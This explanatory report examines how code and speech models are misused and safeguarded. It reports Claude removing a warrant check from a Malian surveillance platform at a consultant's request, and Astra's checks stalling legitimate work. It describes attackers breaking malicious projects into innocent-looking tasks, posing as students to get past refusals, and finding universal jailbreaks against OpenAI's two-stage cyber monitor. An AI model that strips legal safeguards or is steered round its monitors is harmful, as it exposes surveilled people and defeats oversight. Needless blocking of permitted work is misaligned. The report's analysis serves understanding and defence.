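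Outside researchers quoted by Ars Technica doubted that the operation was as autonomous or as new as this suggested. Anthropic had not published technical traces that would let others check its account. Its next large report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), includes such traces for several cases. The table shows how four groups divided the work between December 2025 and August 2026.

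| Attackers | What Claude did | What people did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Ran phishing campaigns and rebuilt malware whenever security software detected it | Chose each target and adjusted the automated workflows | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Did nearly all the work of copying login tokens from a software supplier | Set the goals and demanded ransoms | Over 2,100 sets of tokens, covering more than 40 companies, in about 34 hours |
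| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock | Developed the workflows and took part in break-ins | More than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| One French-speaking activist | Helped to write exploits and built a search engine for stolen personal data | Picked political targets | Access to at least 14 of 42 organisations |

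Anthropic argues that AI has closed much of the gap between governments and lone attackers. The activist's case supports this best, because one person apparently did work that used to need a team. But almost all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see what people typed into Claude but often not what happened afterwards. Nobody knows how far the same people would have got without Claude. Microsoft independently described the Russian group's hotel Wi-Fi attacks, which corroborates the method but doesn't show how much Claude contributed.

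These operations relied on familiar methods (stolen passwords, unpatched machines and phishing) but worked faster and against more victims. Anthropic notes that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so more autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm. It found no cyberattacks that used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and credits their safeguards, though the report would not include attacks that Anthropic failed to detect. Attackers were already doing considerable damage with weaker models.

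Google has seen similar behaviour. ITPro described a case in which a criminal used an AI coding chatbot and prepared instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of agents that work on their own.

Reports of attacks involving AI have also increased. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 published reports of attacks since 2023 in which someone used AI or probably did. The number rose from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack in 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45%). But the tracker counts only published reports, and companies now look much harder for AI use than they did in 2024. It rates the evidence as confirmed for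 only about half of the incidents.

Most known misuse is still less dramatic. AI Brief's *Anthropic maps AI-enabled cyber abuse across 832 banned accounts* (2026) summarises a study of accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds of them used Claude for tasks related to writing malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines in a network they had already entered.

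### The same skills in defence

A programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it, and often has to demonstrate an attack to prove that the flaw is real. Much of what makes a model useful to attackers therefore also makes it useful to defenders. After Astra broke into the browser and the operating system, OpenAI asked it to write reports and patches, and sent the findings to the developers responsible. OpenAI also offers an agent called Aardvark free to some open-source projects to help them find and fix vulnerabilities.

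A public competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, gives an idea of how well automated systems can find and fix software flaws. In the final in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that used commercial language models. DARPA had planted flaws in widely used open-source software. Together, the systems found 54 of them and correctly patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA hadn't planted and supplied patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average.

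OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks, and said this gave defenders an opportunity that might narrow. Astra's results suggest it narrowed within two months. Defenders benefit from usually being able to examine their own source code, but a patch protects only the users who install it. An attacker can also study a new patch to learn what it fixes, then attack everyone who hasn't updated. ExploitBench tests this skill by giving the model the patch along with the flawed program.

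The public version of Astra reviews and patches code but refuses to write demonstration exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI reserves that ability for approved users. The restriction makes attacks harder, but an ordinary programmer may have to trust Astra's report of a flaw without a demonstration that it is real.

### Turning recordings into searchable text

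Speech recognition makes recordings much more useful to whoever has them, though it doesn't help anyone break into a phone network. Without it, someone looking for a name in a collection of audio files has to listen to them all. Software can transcribe the files once and index every word by the recording and second in which it occurs. A search then takes moments, and people can search years later for a name that meant nothing to them when the call took place.

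Suppose a prison system records a million hours of calls a year. If one person can listen for 1,800 hours a year, hearing everything would take about 556 people. When OpenAI began to sell Whisper as an online service in 2023, it charged $0.006 a minute, or 36 cents an hour, so transcribing the same calls would have cost $360,000. Using the fastest recogniser in the March 2026 comparison by Srivastav and colleagues, which processed 3,390 hours of audio per hour, a single processor could finish in

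1,000,000 / 3,390 ≈ 295 hours

or about 12 days. Phone calls are noisier than the clips in that comparison, so the transcripts would contain more errors. For surveillance this may matter less than it would in a clinic, because an investigator can listen to any call that looks interesting. But the person on the recording may still suffer from an error. Whisper has invented violent sentences during pauses, and a keyword search would pick these up as readily as real threats.

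### Is cost the limiting factor?

In its published description of Whisper, OpenAI acknowledges that the model could let more people build surveillance tools or expand existing ones, because it makes transcribing large volumes of audio affordable. But OpenAI also expects that, in practice, the cost of transcription "is not the limiting factor" for surveillance projects. These statements are in tension, and documented cases partly support each.

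Rich governments could transcribe intercepted calls before Whisper existed. In 2015, The Intercept published documents from Edward Snowden showing that the US National Security Agency had been turning intercepted calls into searchable text for years. In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Their sources said the unit had turned to Microsoft because its own servers lacked the space and computing power, which suggests that it was limited by storage and computing capacity in general rather than by the price of transcription. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services in September after an investigation.

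American prisons and jails recorded most calls long before they could search them well. In 2021, the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported that several used Verus, a product from LEO Technologies that transcribes calls with Amazon's speech recognition and scans them for keywords. The stated purposes included preventing suicides and violence, but a jail in Alabama had also used it to look for calls in which prisoners praised the building's cleanliness, which might help the jail fight lawsuits. Few officials would have paid someone to listen to thousands of calls for that purpose, but automatic transcription made even such a trivial search cheap enough to be worthwhile.

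The prison phone company Securus trained a language model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons to look for signs of planned crimes, MIT Technology Review reported in December 2025. Prisoners know that the company records their calls, but critics point out that they can hardly refuse if they want to speak to their families. The article also reports that the Federal Communications Commission restricted companies in 2024 from charging prisoners for most security costs, then voted in October 2025 to let them pass on the costs of recording and monitoring, including transcription and AI tools. Companies had lobbied for the change, so cost evidently affects how much monitoring they provide, although transcription is only part of that cost.

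Code models can do the work of software engineers, who can be harder to find than money. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a platform called Lakana 360, built for Mali's state intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can use a language model to write a dossier on any phone number. One person, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude as the main engineering workforce. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) presents the case as part of a wider trend of spying becoming easier.

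Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. That requirement might have limited the system, because the intelligence service already had access to the networks and cheap models supplied the labour. At the consultant's request, however, Claude removed the warrant check from the part that writes the dossiers, which took only a few lines of code. Anthropic closed the account, but the platform runs on the agency's own computers with local models, so the ban did not affect the finished product.

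OpenAI was therefore probably right about the largest agencies, which could already afford transcription. The claim is less convincing for a county jail or a small state, and it overlooks how automatic transcription changes the purpose of surveillance. Investigators used to have to choose whom to listen to because listening was expensive, but now they can search everyone's calls before choosing their suspects.

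### Meeting note-takers and consent

Many people now encounter speech recognition at work through AI note-takers, which produce a transcript and summary of an online meeting. The note-taker either joins as an extra participant or records the sound from one person's computer without appearing in the meeting. Usually one participant has chosen the product and agreed to its terms, and the others may not know it is there.

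US federal law allows recording a conversation if one party consents. California and about a dozen other states generally require everyone's consent for private conversations, and Californians can sue for $5,000 per violation. These laws date from the age of wiretaps and tape recorders, so courts now have to decide whether a transcription company is more like a participant's tape recorder or an eavesdropper.

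In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued Google because its software had transcribed and analysed their calls. Google argued that it was only a tool for its business customers and couldn't use the calls for its own purposes without their permission. In February 2025, a federal judge in California let the case proceed. She applied a test of whether Google was capable of using the calls for itself, even if it had not done so. Another court in California took a similar view that August in a case against ConverseNow, whose AI takes phone orders for restaurants. Both rulings came at an early stage and didn't decide whether the companies had broken the law.

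The best-known case about meetings is *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in California in August 2025. Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, says that Otter's note-taker recorded him without his consent and that the company used such recordings to train its models. Otter says in its policies that it removes identifying details before training and that account holders are responsible for getting any necessary permission. Brewer objects that Otter is passing its own legal duty to its users. The person who wants the notes also has little reason to interrupt a meeting to ask for consent.

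An AI-generated medical record can make it harder to tell whether a patient agreed to be recorded. In November 2025, a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that it had used an AI scribe to record his appointment without asking him. According to the complaint, his medical record stated that he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. Scribes can add such a sentence to every note automatically. If that happened here, the sentence would be no evidence that he consented, even if the software transcribed everything else accurately.

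### Recognising a voice

Writing down what people say is a separate task from working out who said it. For the second task, a different network turns a sample of speech into a list of numbers called a voiceprint, trained so that samples from the same person get similar lists. To compare two voiceprints a and b, software commonly calculates

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. If the result exceeds a chosen threshold, the software reports a match.

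A note-taking app can use voiceprints, which are numerical representations of voices, to separate "Speaker 1" from "Speaker 2" within one meeting and then discard them. It has to store them to recognise the same person next week. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect a voiceprint. In December 2025, an Illinois woman sued the note-taking company Fireflies.AI, alleging that it had collected her voiceprint in an online meeting although she had never signed up. Removing names from a transcript may not protect people much if the company keeps their voiceprints.

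The Intercept and The Appeal reported in 2019 that prison authorities in several states, including New York and Texas, had collected voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of prisoners. Some prisoners had to record a voice sample to use the phone. The software could also search for the voices of people outside prison who had received calls, without their consent.

Anthropic lists voice identification among the functions of the Malian platform, which uses it to follow a speaker from one SIM card to another. People can then no longer avoid tracking simply by changing phones, because they can't easily change their voices. Voice identification would also produce mistakes. If the software wrongly matched two different people once in 10,000 comparisons, a search for one voice among 25 million people would return about 2,500 wrong matches and at most one right one. Investigators could narrow these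 down by location or contacts, but they might still suspect an innocent person who sounds like the target and lives in the same district.

OpenAI warns that Whisper may be able to recognise some individuals without extra training. There is little evidence for this, because early versions that guessed speakers' names were almost always wrong, and OpenAI says nobody has thoroughly tested Whisper's ability to classify speakers. Anyone who wants to identify voices can add a separate network built for that.

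### What a request reveals

Someone who asks a chat system how to poison a neighbour reveals their purpose, as do some people who ask for code. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group building tools to spy on people inside Iran. The safeguards worked less well when the group split the work into small, ordinary-looking web development tasks. A fake login page needs the same boxes and buttons as a real one, so the model could distinguish them only if it had information about where the passwords would go.

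Attackers also lie about their purpose. Google found some who posed as students to get past a model's refusals. A real student doing a capture-the-flag exercise might send the same request, so a stricter model would turn away some of the people who most need to learn. On OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to defeat refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure whether a model refuses disguised requests that OpenAI has already classed as harmful, but not whether it would notice that 50 harmless requests together produce spyware.

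With speech, the purpose of a request usually can't be inferred even from the complete request. A journalist with a permitted interview, a jealous husband with a hidden microphone and an intelligence agency with a stolen call all submit an audio file and ask for a transcript. The recording might include someone saying "this call is being recorded", but the lack of such a notice is weak evidence of misuse, because many places allow a participant to record without telling the others. Secret recordings can also be justified, as when a woman records her partner's threats and may need the transcript for the police.

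OpenAI cautions against using Whisper to transcribe people recorded without their consent, but the model can't enforce this. Training it to refuse wouldn't help, because the audio doesn't show whether the people recorded agreed or a court gave permission. A company that transcribes audio on its own servers might notice an account uploading a whole country's phone calls, but with a downloaded model, as in Mali, nobody outside the agency would see that activity.

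## Do release rules and safeguards made for chat systems work here?

Most safeguards for chat systems assume that the developer runs the model, sees the requests and can recognise harmful ones by reading them. OpenAI's first code model, released in 2021, met the first two conditions, but Whisper, released a year later, met none.

### One company, two kinds of release

In August 2021, OpenAI opened Codex to a limited group of developers, who sent requests over the internet to a model that stayed on OpenAI's computers. In September 2022, OpenAI published Whisper's code and weights under a licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose.

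| | Codex as a hosted service | Whisper as open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | OpenAI could watch for abuse and unusual volumes of requests | OpenAI can't see what people transcribe on their own computers |
| Correction | A fix could reach every customer at once | Users get a fix only if they install it |
| Withdrawal | OpenAI closed the service in 2023 | Existing copies keep working |
| Research | Outsiders could test the output but not examine or keep the model | Outsiders can examine it, retrain it and repeat old experiments |
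| Privacy | Customers had to send their code to OpenAI | Users can keep recordings on their own computers |

Withdrawing a model can also cause harm. In March 2023, OpenAI gave Codex customers about three days' notice that it was closing the service. Researchers objected that nobody could repeat their published experiments without it, and OpenAI then kept Codex available for approved research.

One advantage of hosting a model is that customers get improvements without doing anything, and Whisper may be an example. OpenAI began selling Whisper as an online service in 2023, alongside the free download. When Koenecke and colleagues repeated their tests that December, most of the invented sentences had gone. They believe a November update was the reason. If so, people running an older downloaded copy did not get the improvement.

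### A hazard analysis for code models

Engineers use hazard analysis for aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill people. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, describe how OpenAI adapted it for Codex:

1. Test what the model can do, because the likelihood of many hazards depends on it.
2. List possible sources of harm, including the uses of the code, the design of the product, the law and the effect on jobs.
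3. For each hazard, describe what would trigger it and what would follow.
4. Rate its severity and its likelihood.
5. Look up the combination in a table to decide whether the risk is acceptable.
6. Choose controls, estimate the rating with them in place, and keep checking that they work.

The table for the fifth step looks like this:

| Severity | A: Frequent | B: Probable | C: Occasional | D: Remote | E: Improbable |
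|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Catastrophic | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Accept after review |
| 2: Critical | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept after review |
| 3: Major | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept after review | Accept after review |
| 4: Minor | Accept after review | Accept after review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

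For example, Codex tends to continue buggy code with more bugs. The team rated this 2B, which means "stop and fix". They expected security scanners, extra training and better documentation to lower the rating to 2C, which still leaves the decision to senior managers.

The team had little data, so these ratings are expert judgements, and some are hard to follow. The team rated the danger that Codex would help someone build a weapons system at 1E, because Codex could only write small, tightly specified programs. They expected limits on requests and on helper functions to reduce this to 3E. Such limits might make the software harder to write but wouldn't make a finished weapon less deadly, so it is unclear why the severity should fall. The change doesn't affect the decision, because both ratings mean "accept after review".

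### How hard is the request?

For the first step, Khlaaf and colleagues rated the difficulty of the specification, the description of what a program should do. Earlier measures were mostly based on the finished code, but complicated code doesn't necessarily mean the problem was hard. A specification is harder if it states only a general purpose and leaves the design to the programmer, or if it requires certain kinds of reasoning, such as those in the table.

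| What the program must get right | Example | How Codex did |
|---|---|---|
| Several connected variables | Calculate a fare from age, distance, day and ticket type | Well with two or three variables, badly with four or more |
| Behaviour over time | Never divide by zero | Well on short requests, badly on complex and unusual ones |
| Simultaneous processes | Never sell one seat to two people who click at the same moment | No correct solutions |
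| Flow of information | Never let a failed login reveal whether the account exists | The team judged it beyond Codex |

The last row remained difficult for the agents that Wu and colleagues tested in 2026. Khlaaf and colleagues also anticipated that programmers would trust Codex too much and miss errors they would otherwise have caught, which they called "falling asleep at the wheel". They proposed detecting malicious requests with classifiers, which OpenAI now uses.

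The published list of hazards for Codex, which is admittedly incomplete, has no entry for a model that runs commands or obeys instructions hidden in a file. The severity scale counts damage to property as a harm, so it could have covered a deleted drive. But the analysis was based on Codex suggesting code to a person, and several of the proposed controls depend on that person. Highlighting generated code, or adding delays to encourage people to review it, does little when an agent works overnight with nobody there to review its code.

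They also proposed detecting users who tricked the code model into holding a conversation, perhaps by checking whether its replies contained code. OpenAI now offers a single model for both coding and conversation.

### What conversational tests leave out

The earlier *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) contains the same disclaimer about conversational tests as the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, and adds that OpenAI would not use GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in any general chat product. The tests use difficult conversations based on real ones, and a grader checks the replies for anything that OpenAI's policies forbid. Both code models did about as well as the general models OpenAI compared them with.

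An agent could pass such a test and still be dangerous. If a programmer asks it to clean up a folder and it deletes a spreadsheet, neither the request nor the agent's reply contains anything forbidden.

OpenAI therefore also tested its code models for destructive actions, prompt injection and hacking skills. It separately tested whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused to write malware. OpenAI had trained the model on synthetic requests combined with code snippets and computer set-ups, then tested it on cases its policy experts had chosen. The model refused all of them, as GPT-5-Codex had, while the earlier codex-1 refused 98%.

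This is still a refusal test, though, and it doesn't cover harmful projects split into ordinary tasks. OpenAI lists such projects among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex and calls the problem under-studied.

OpenAI has tests for GPT-6 Astra that judge an agent's actions as well as its final reply. If an agent sent a threatening email, then apologised and declined to write another, a grader who read only the last message would count that as a refusal.

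Conversational tests are still worth running on OpenAI's current models because people chat with them too. The tests may also catch side effects of training on code, such as the harmful answers Betley and colleagues found after fine-tuning models on insecure programs.

The nearest thing to a refusal test for a speech recogniser is to give it a recording without speech, which should produce a blank transcript. OpenAI acknowledges in Whisper's model card (its published description of the model) that Whisper sometimes invents text, but doesn't say there how often.

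### Monitoring a model that can attack computers

When OpenAI began to treat its models as highly capable of cyberattacks, it sorted requests to GPT-5.3-Codex into categories. It couldn't train the models to refuse all security work, because defenders need the same skills as attackers.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Educational or legitimate security work that someone might misuse | Help fully |
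| High-risk dual use | Complex exploits, scanning on a large scale | Help as far as possible without the high-risk details |
| Harmful action | Stealing passwords, writing working malware, destroying data on other people's systems | Refuse, or offer a safe alternative |

A monitor outside the model checks requests and responses in two stages. A fast classifier first flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then assigns the flagged content to a category. OpenAI can use the result to block a response, switch the user to a less capable model or investigate the account.

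Two measures describe how well such a monitor works:

recall = dangerous items flagged / all dangerous items

precision = dangerous items flagged / all items flagged

On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second stage had 88.8% recall and 24.1% precision for the model's responses. If the set contained 100 dangerous responses, the monitor would flag about 89 of them, along with about 280 that it should have let through. For users' prompts, recall was 77.8% and precision was 37.1%. The first stage can also miss some dangerous material, because OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of security-related content.

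The examples included borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, so the figures are a poor guide to how it performs on ordinary traffic. OpenAI accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous requests. It admits that the false alarms add to reviewers' work, which can delay finding real attackers.

OpenAI also had people spend 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks that would get past the monitor. A universal jailbreak is a way of wording requests that works for many different forbidden requests. Six methods worked on all six sample requests, and another 14 worked on at least four. OpenAI concluded that defeating the monitor takes a lot of effort, but the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It obtained forbidden material for 77.8% of test requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

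An attacker who makes 200 attempts is easier to notice than one who succeeds immediately. OpenAI therefore tracks warning signs for each account over time and can issue a warning, restrict access or ban the user. Companies that build products on its models can attach an identifier to each customer's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one customer instead of cutting off the whole company. These measures would not work if people ran the model on their own computers.

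### Trusted access and its costs

Since the wording of a security request often doesn't reveal its purpose, OpenAI also checks who is asking. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a programme in which people who often use GPT-5.3-Codex for high-risk security work must verify their identity to keep that access. Approved uses include analysing malware and testing a client's defences with permission, but stealing data and unauthorised attacks remain forbidden.

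OpenAI illustrates the difference with an example in which a user asks GPT-5.5 to write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. By default, the system either flags the chat as a possible security risk or offers only defensive help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the model writes the attack code and a vulnerable server to test it on.

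OpenAI has since divided this access into tiers. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model* (Tarre, 2026) describes two that the company added in August. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, while Daybreak Red adds models for more advanced tasks such as testing exploits. In November, OpenAI introduced a newer specialist model, GPT‑6 Cyber. *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that access is limited to authorised security researchers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training the model to stay within the limits those researchers set.

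Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review a paused action and continue. When a company's own software calls the model directly, the task stops, so a business that leaves an agent running overnight could find the job unfinished in the morning.

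Some of these interruptions come from a second monitor, which looks for unauthorised actions by the model rather than misuse by the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company runs this monitor whenever Astra uses tools, and that doing so takes significant computing power. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, so an innocent user whose account is labelled this way may get less help even with ordinary security questions.

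OpenAI acknowledges that identity checks can also fail to stop criminals, who might pass them or return under a new name after a ban. When it launched trusted access in February, the company expected other providers to offer similar abilities soon, including in open-weight models. If they do, OpenAI's restrictions can only delay attackers, giving defenders time to fix flaws.

### Warnings that OpenAI can't enforce

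OpenAI advises against using Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where transcript errors could have serious consequences. It also says the model isn't suitable for inferring people's personal characteristics, and urges users to test it in their own setting before relying on it. But OpenAI recognises in the same document that after release "it is impossible to restrict access to only 'intended' uses".

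The warnings are sensible, but they only help if someone reads them and has a reason to comply. Companies have built medical scribes on Whisper despite the warnings. A doctor who buys one may never have heard of Whisper, even though its developers may know about the warnings. The licence permits any use, so ignoring the warnings doesn't breach it. A stricter licence would have given OpenAI grounds to object, but OpenAI would still have had to find out how people were using their copies.

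### Protections that don't come with the weights

Whisper's checks for silence, repetition and low confidence are part of the software around the model, so whether they run depends on which software a company uses. OpenAI's own program applies them by default. In Transformers, a widely used library for running models, the programmer has to switch them on. The first example in Whisper's model card leaves them off, so a programmer who copies it gets a working transcriber without the checks. A later example shows how to enable them.

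Companies with many users often run models with vLLM, a program built to handle many requests efficiently. Zolkepli reports that vLLM has no settings for any of the three checks or for controlling whether the model sees its previous text.

Losing the check for silence probably matters little, since it caught few cases of invented text over city noise in Aparin and colleagues' tests. Losing the check for repetition could do more damage. Zolkepli tested several Whisper models on recordings of a phrase repeated a known number of times, without the retries that this check normally triggers. In the worst 5% of clips, Whisper large-v3-turbo wrote the phrase at least 18 times as often as the speaker said it. Large-v3 rarely had this problem, so the danger depends on the model as well as the software.

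A company can restore some of the protection by calculating the compression ratio from the finished text and putting a voice detector in front of the model, but only if it knows the original checks are missing. A chat model's refusals stay in the weights when someone downloads it, though later training can weaken them. The only comparable behaviour in Whisper's weights is its tendency to mark silence, which often fails.

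### What open weights give in return

Whisper's weights also let a hospital transcribe a consultation on its own computers, whereas using a hosted service would send the patient's voice to an outside company. Zolkepli points out that Whisper can run on a laptop and covers 99 languages. NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 has a lower average error rate on the 25 European languages that both support (8.1% against 9.9% for Whisper large-v3), but it doesn't work in the other languages Whisper covers. If OpenAI could withdraw Whisper from everyone, many speakers of those languages would have fewer alternatives than English speakers.

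Open weights also let outsiders look for the parts of the network that contribute to a fault, as Wang and colleagues did for the invented sentences. This requires access to the network. Outsiders can sometimes discover a fault without the weights, as Koenecke and colleagues did when they found the invented sentences using OpenAI's paid service.

Outsiders can then try to repair the model. Zolkepli retrained Whisper to invent less text and published the test recordings, the list of invented phrases and the generated speech so that other developers can build on the work. A Codex customer who found a fault could only report it and wait for OpenAI to act.

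Repairs spread slowly, however. People download the original large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month, and those copies don't include Zolkepli's changes. Attackers can also study the weights, which is how Raina and colleagues made the sounds that silence Whisper. A hospital that runs its own copy therefore has to watch for faults, test new versions and decide when to stop using an old one, all of which OpenAI did for Codex customers.
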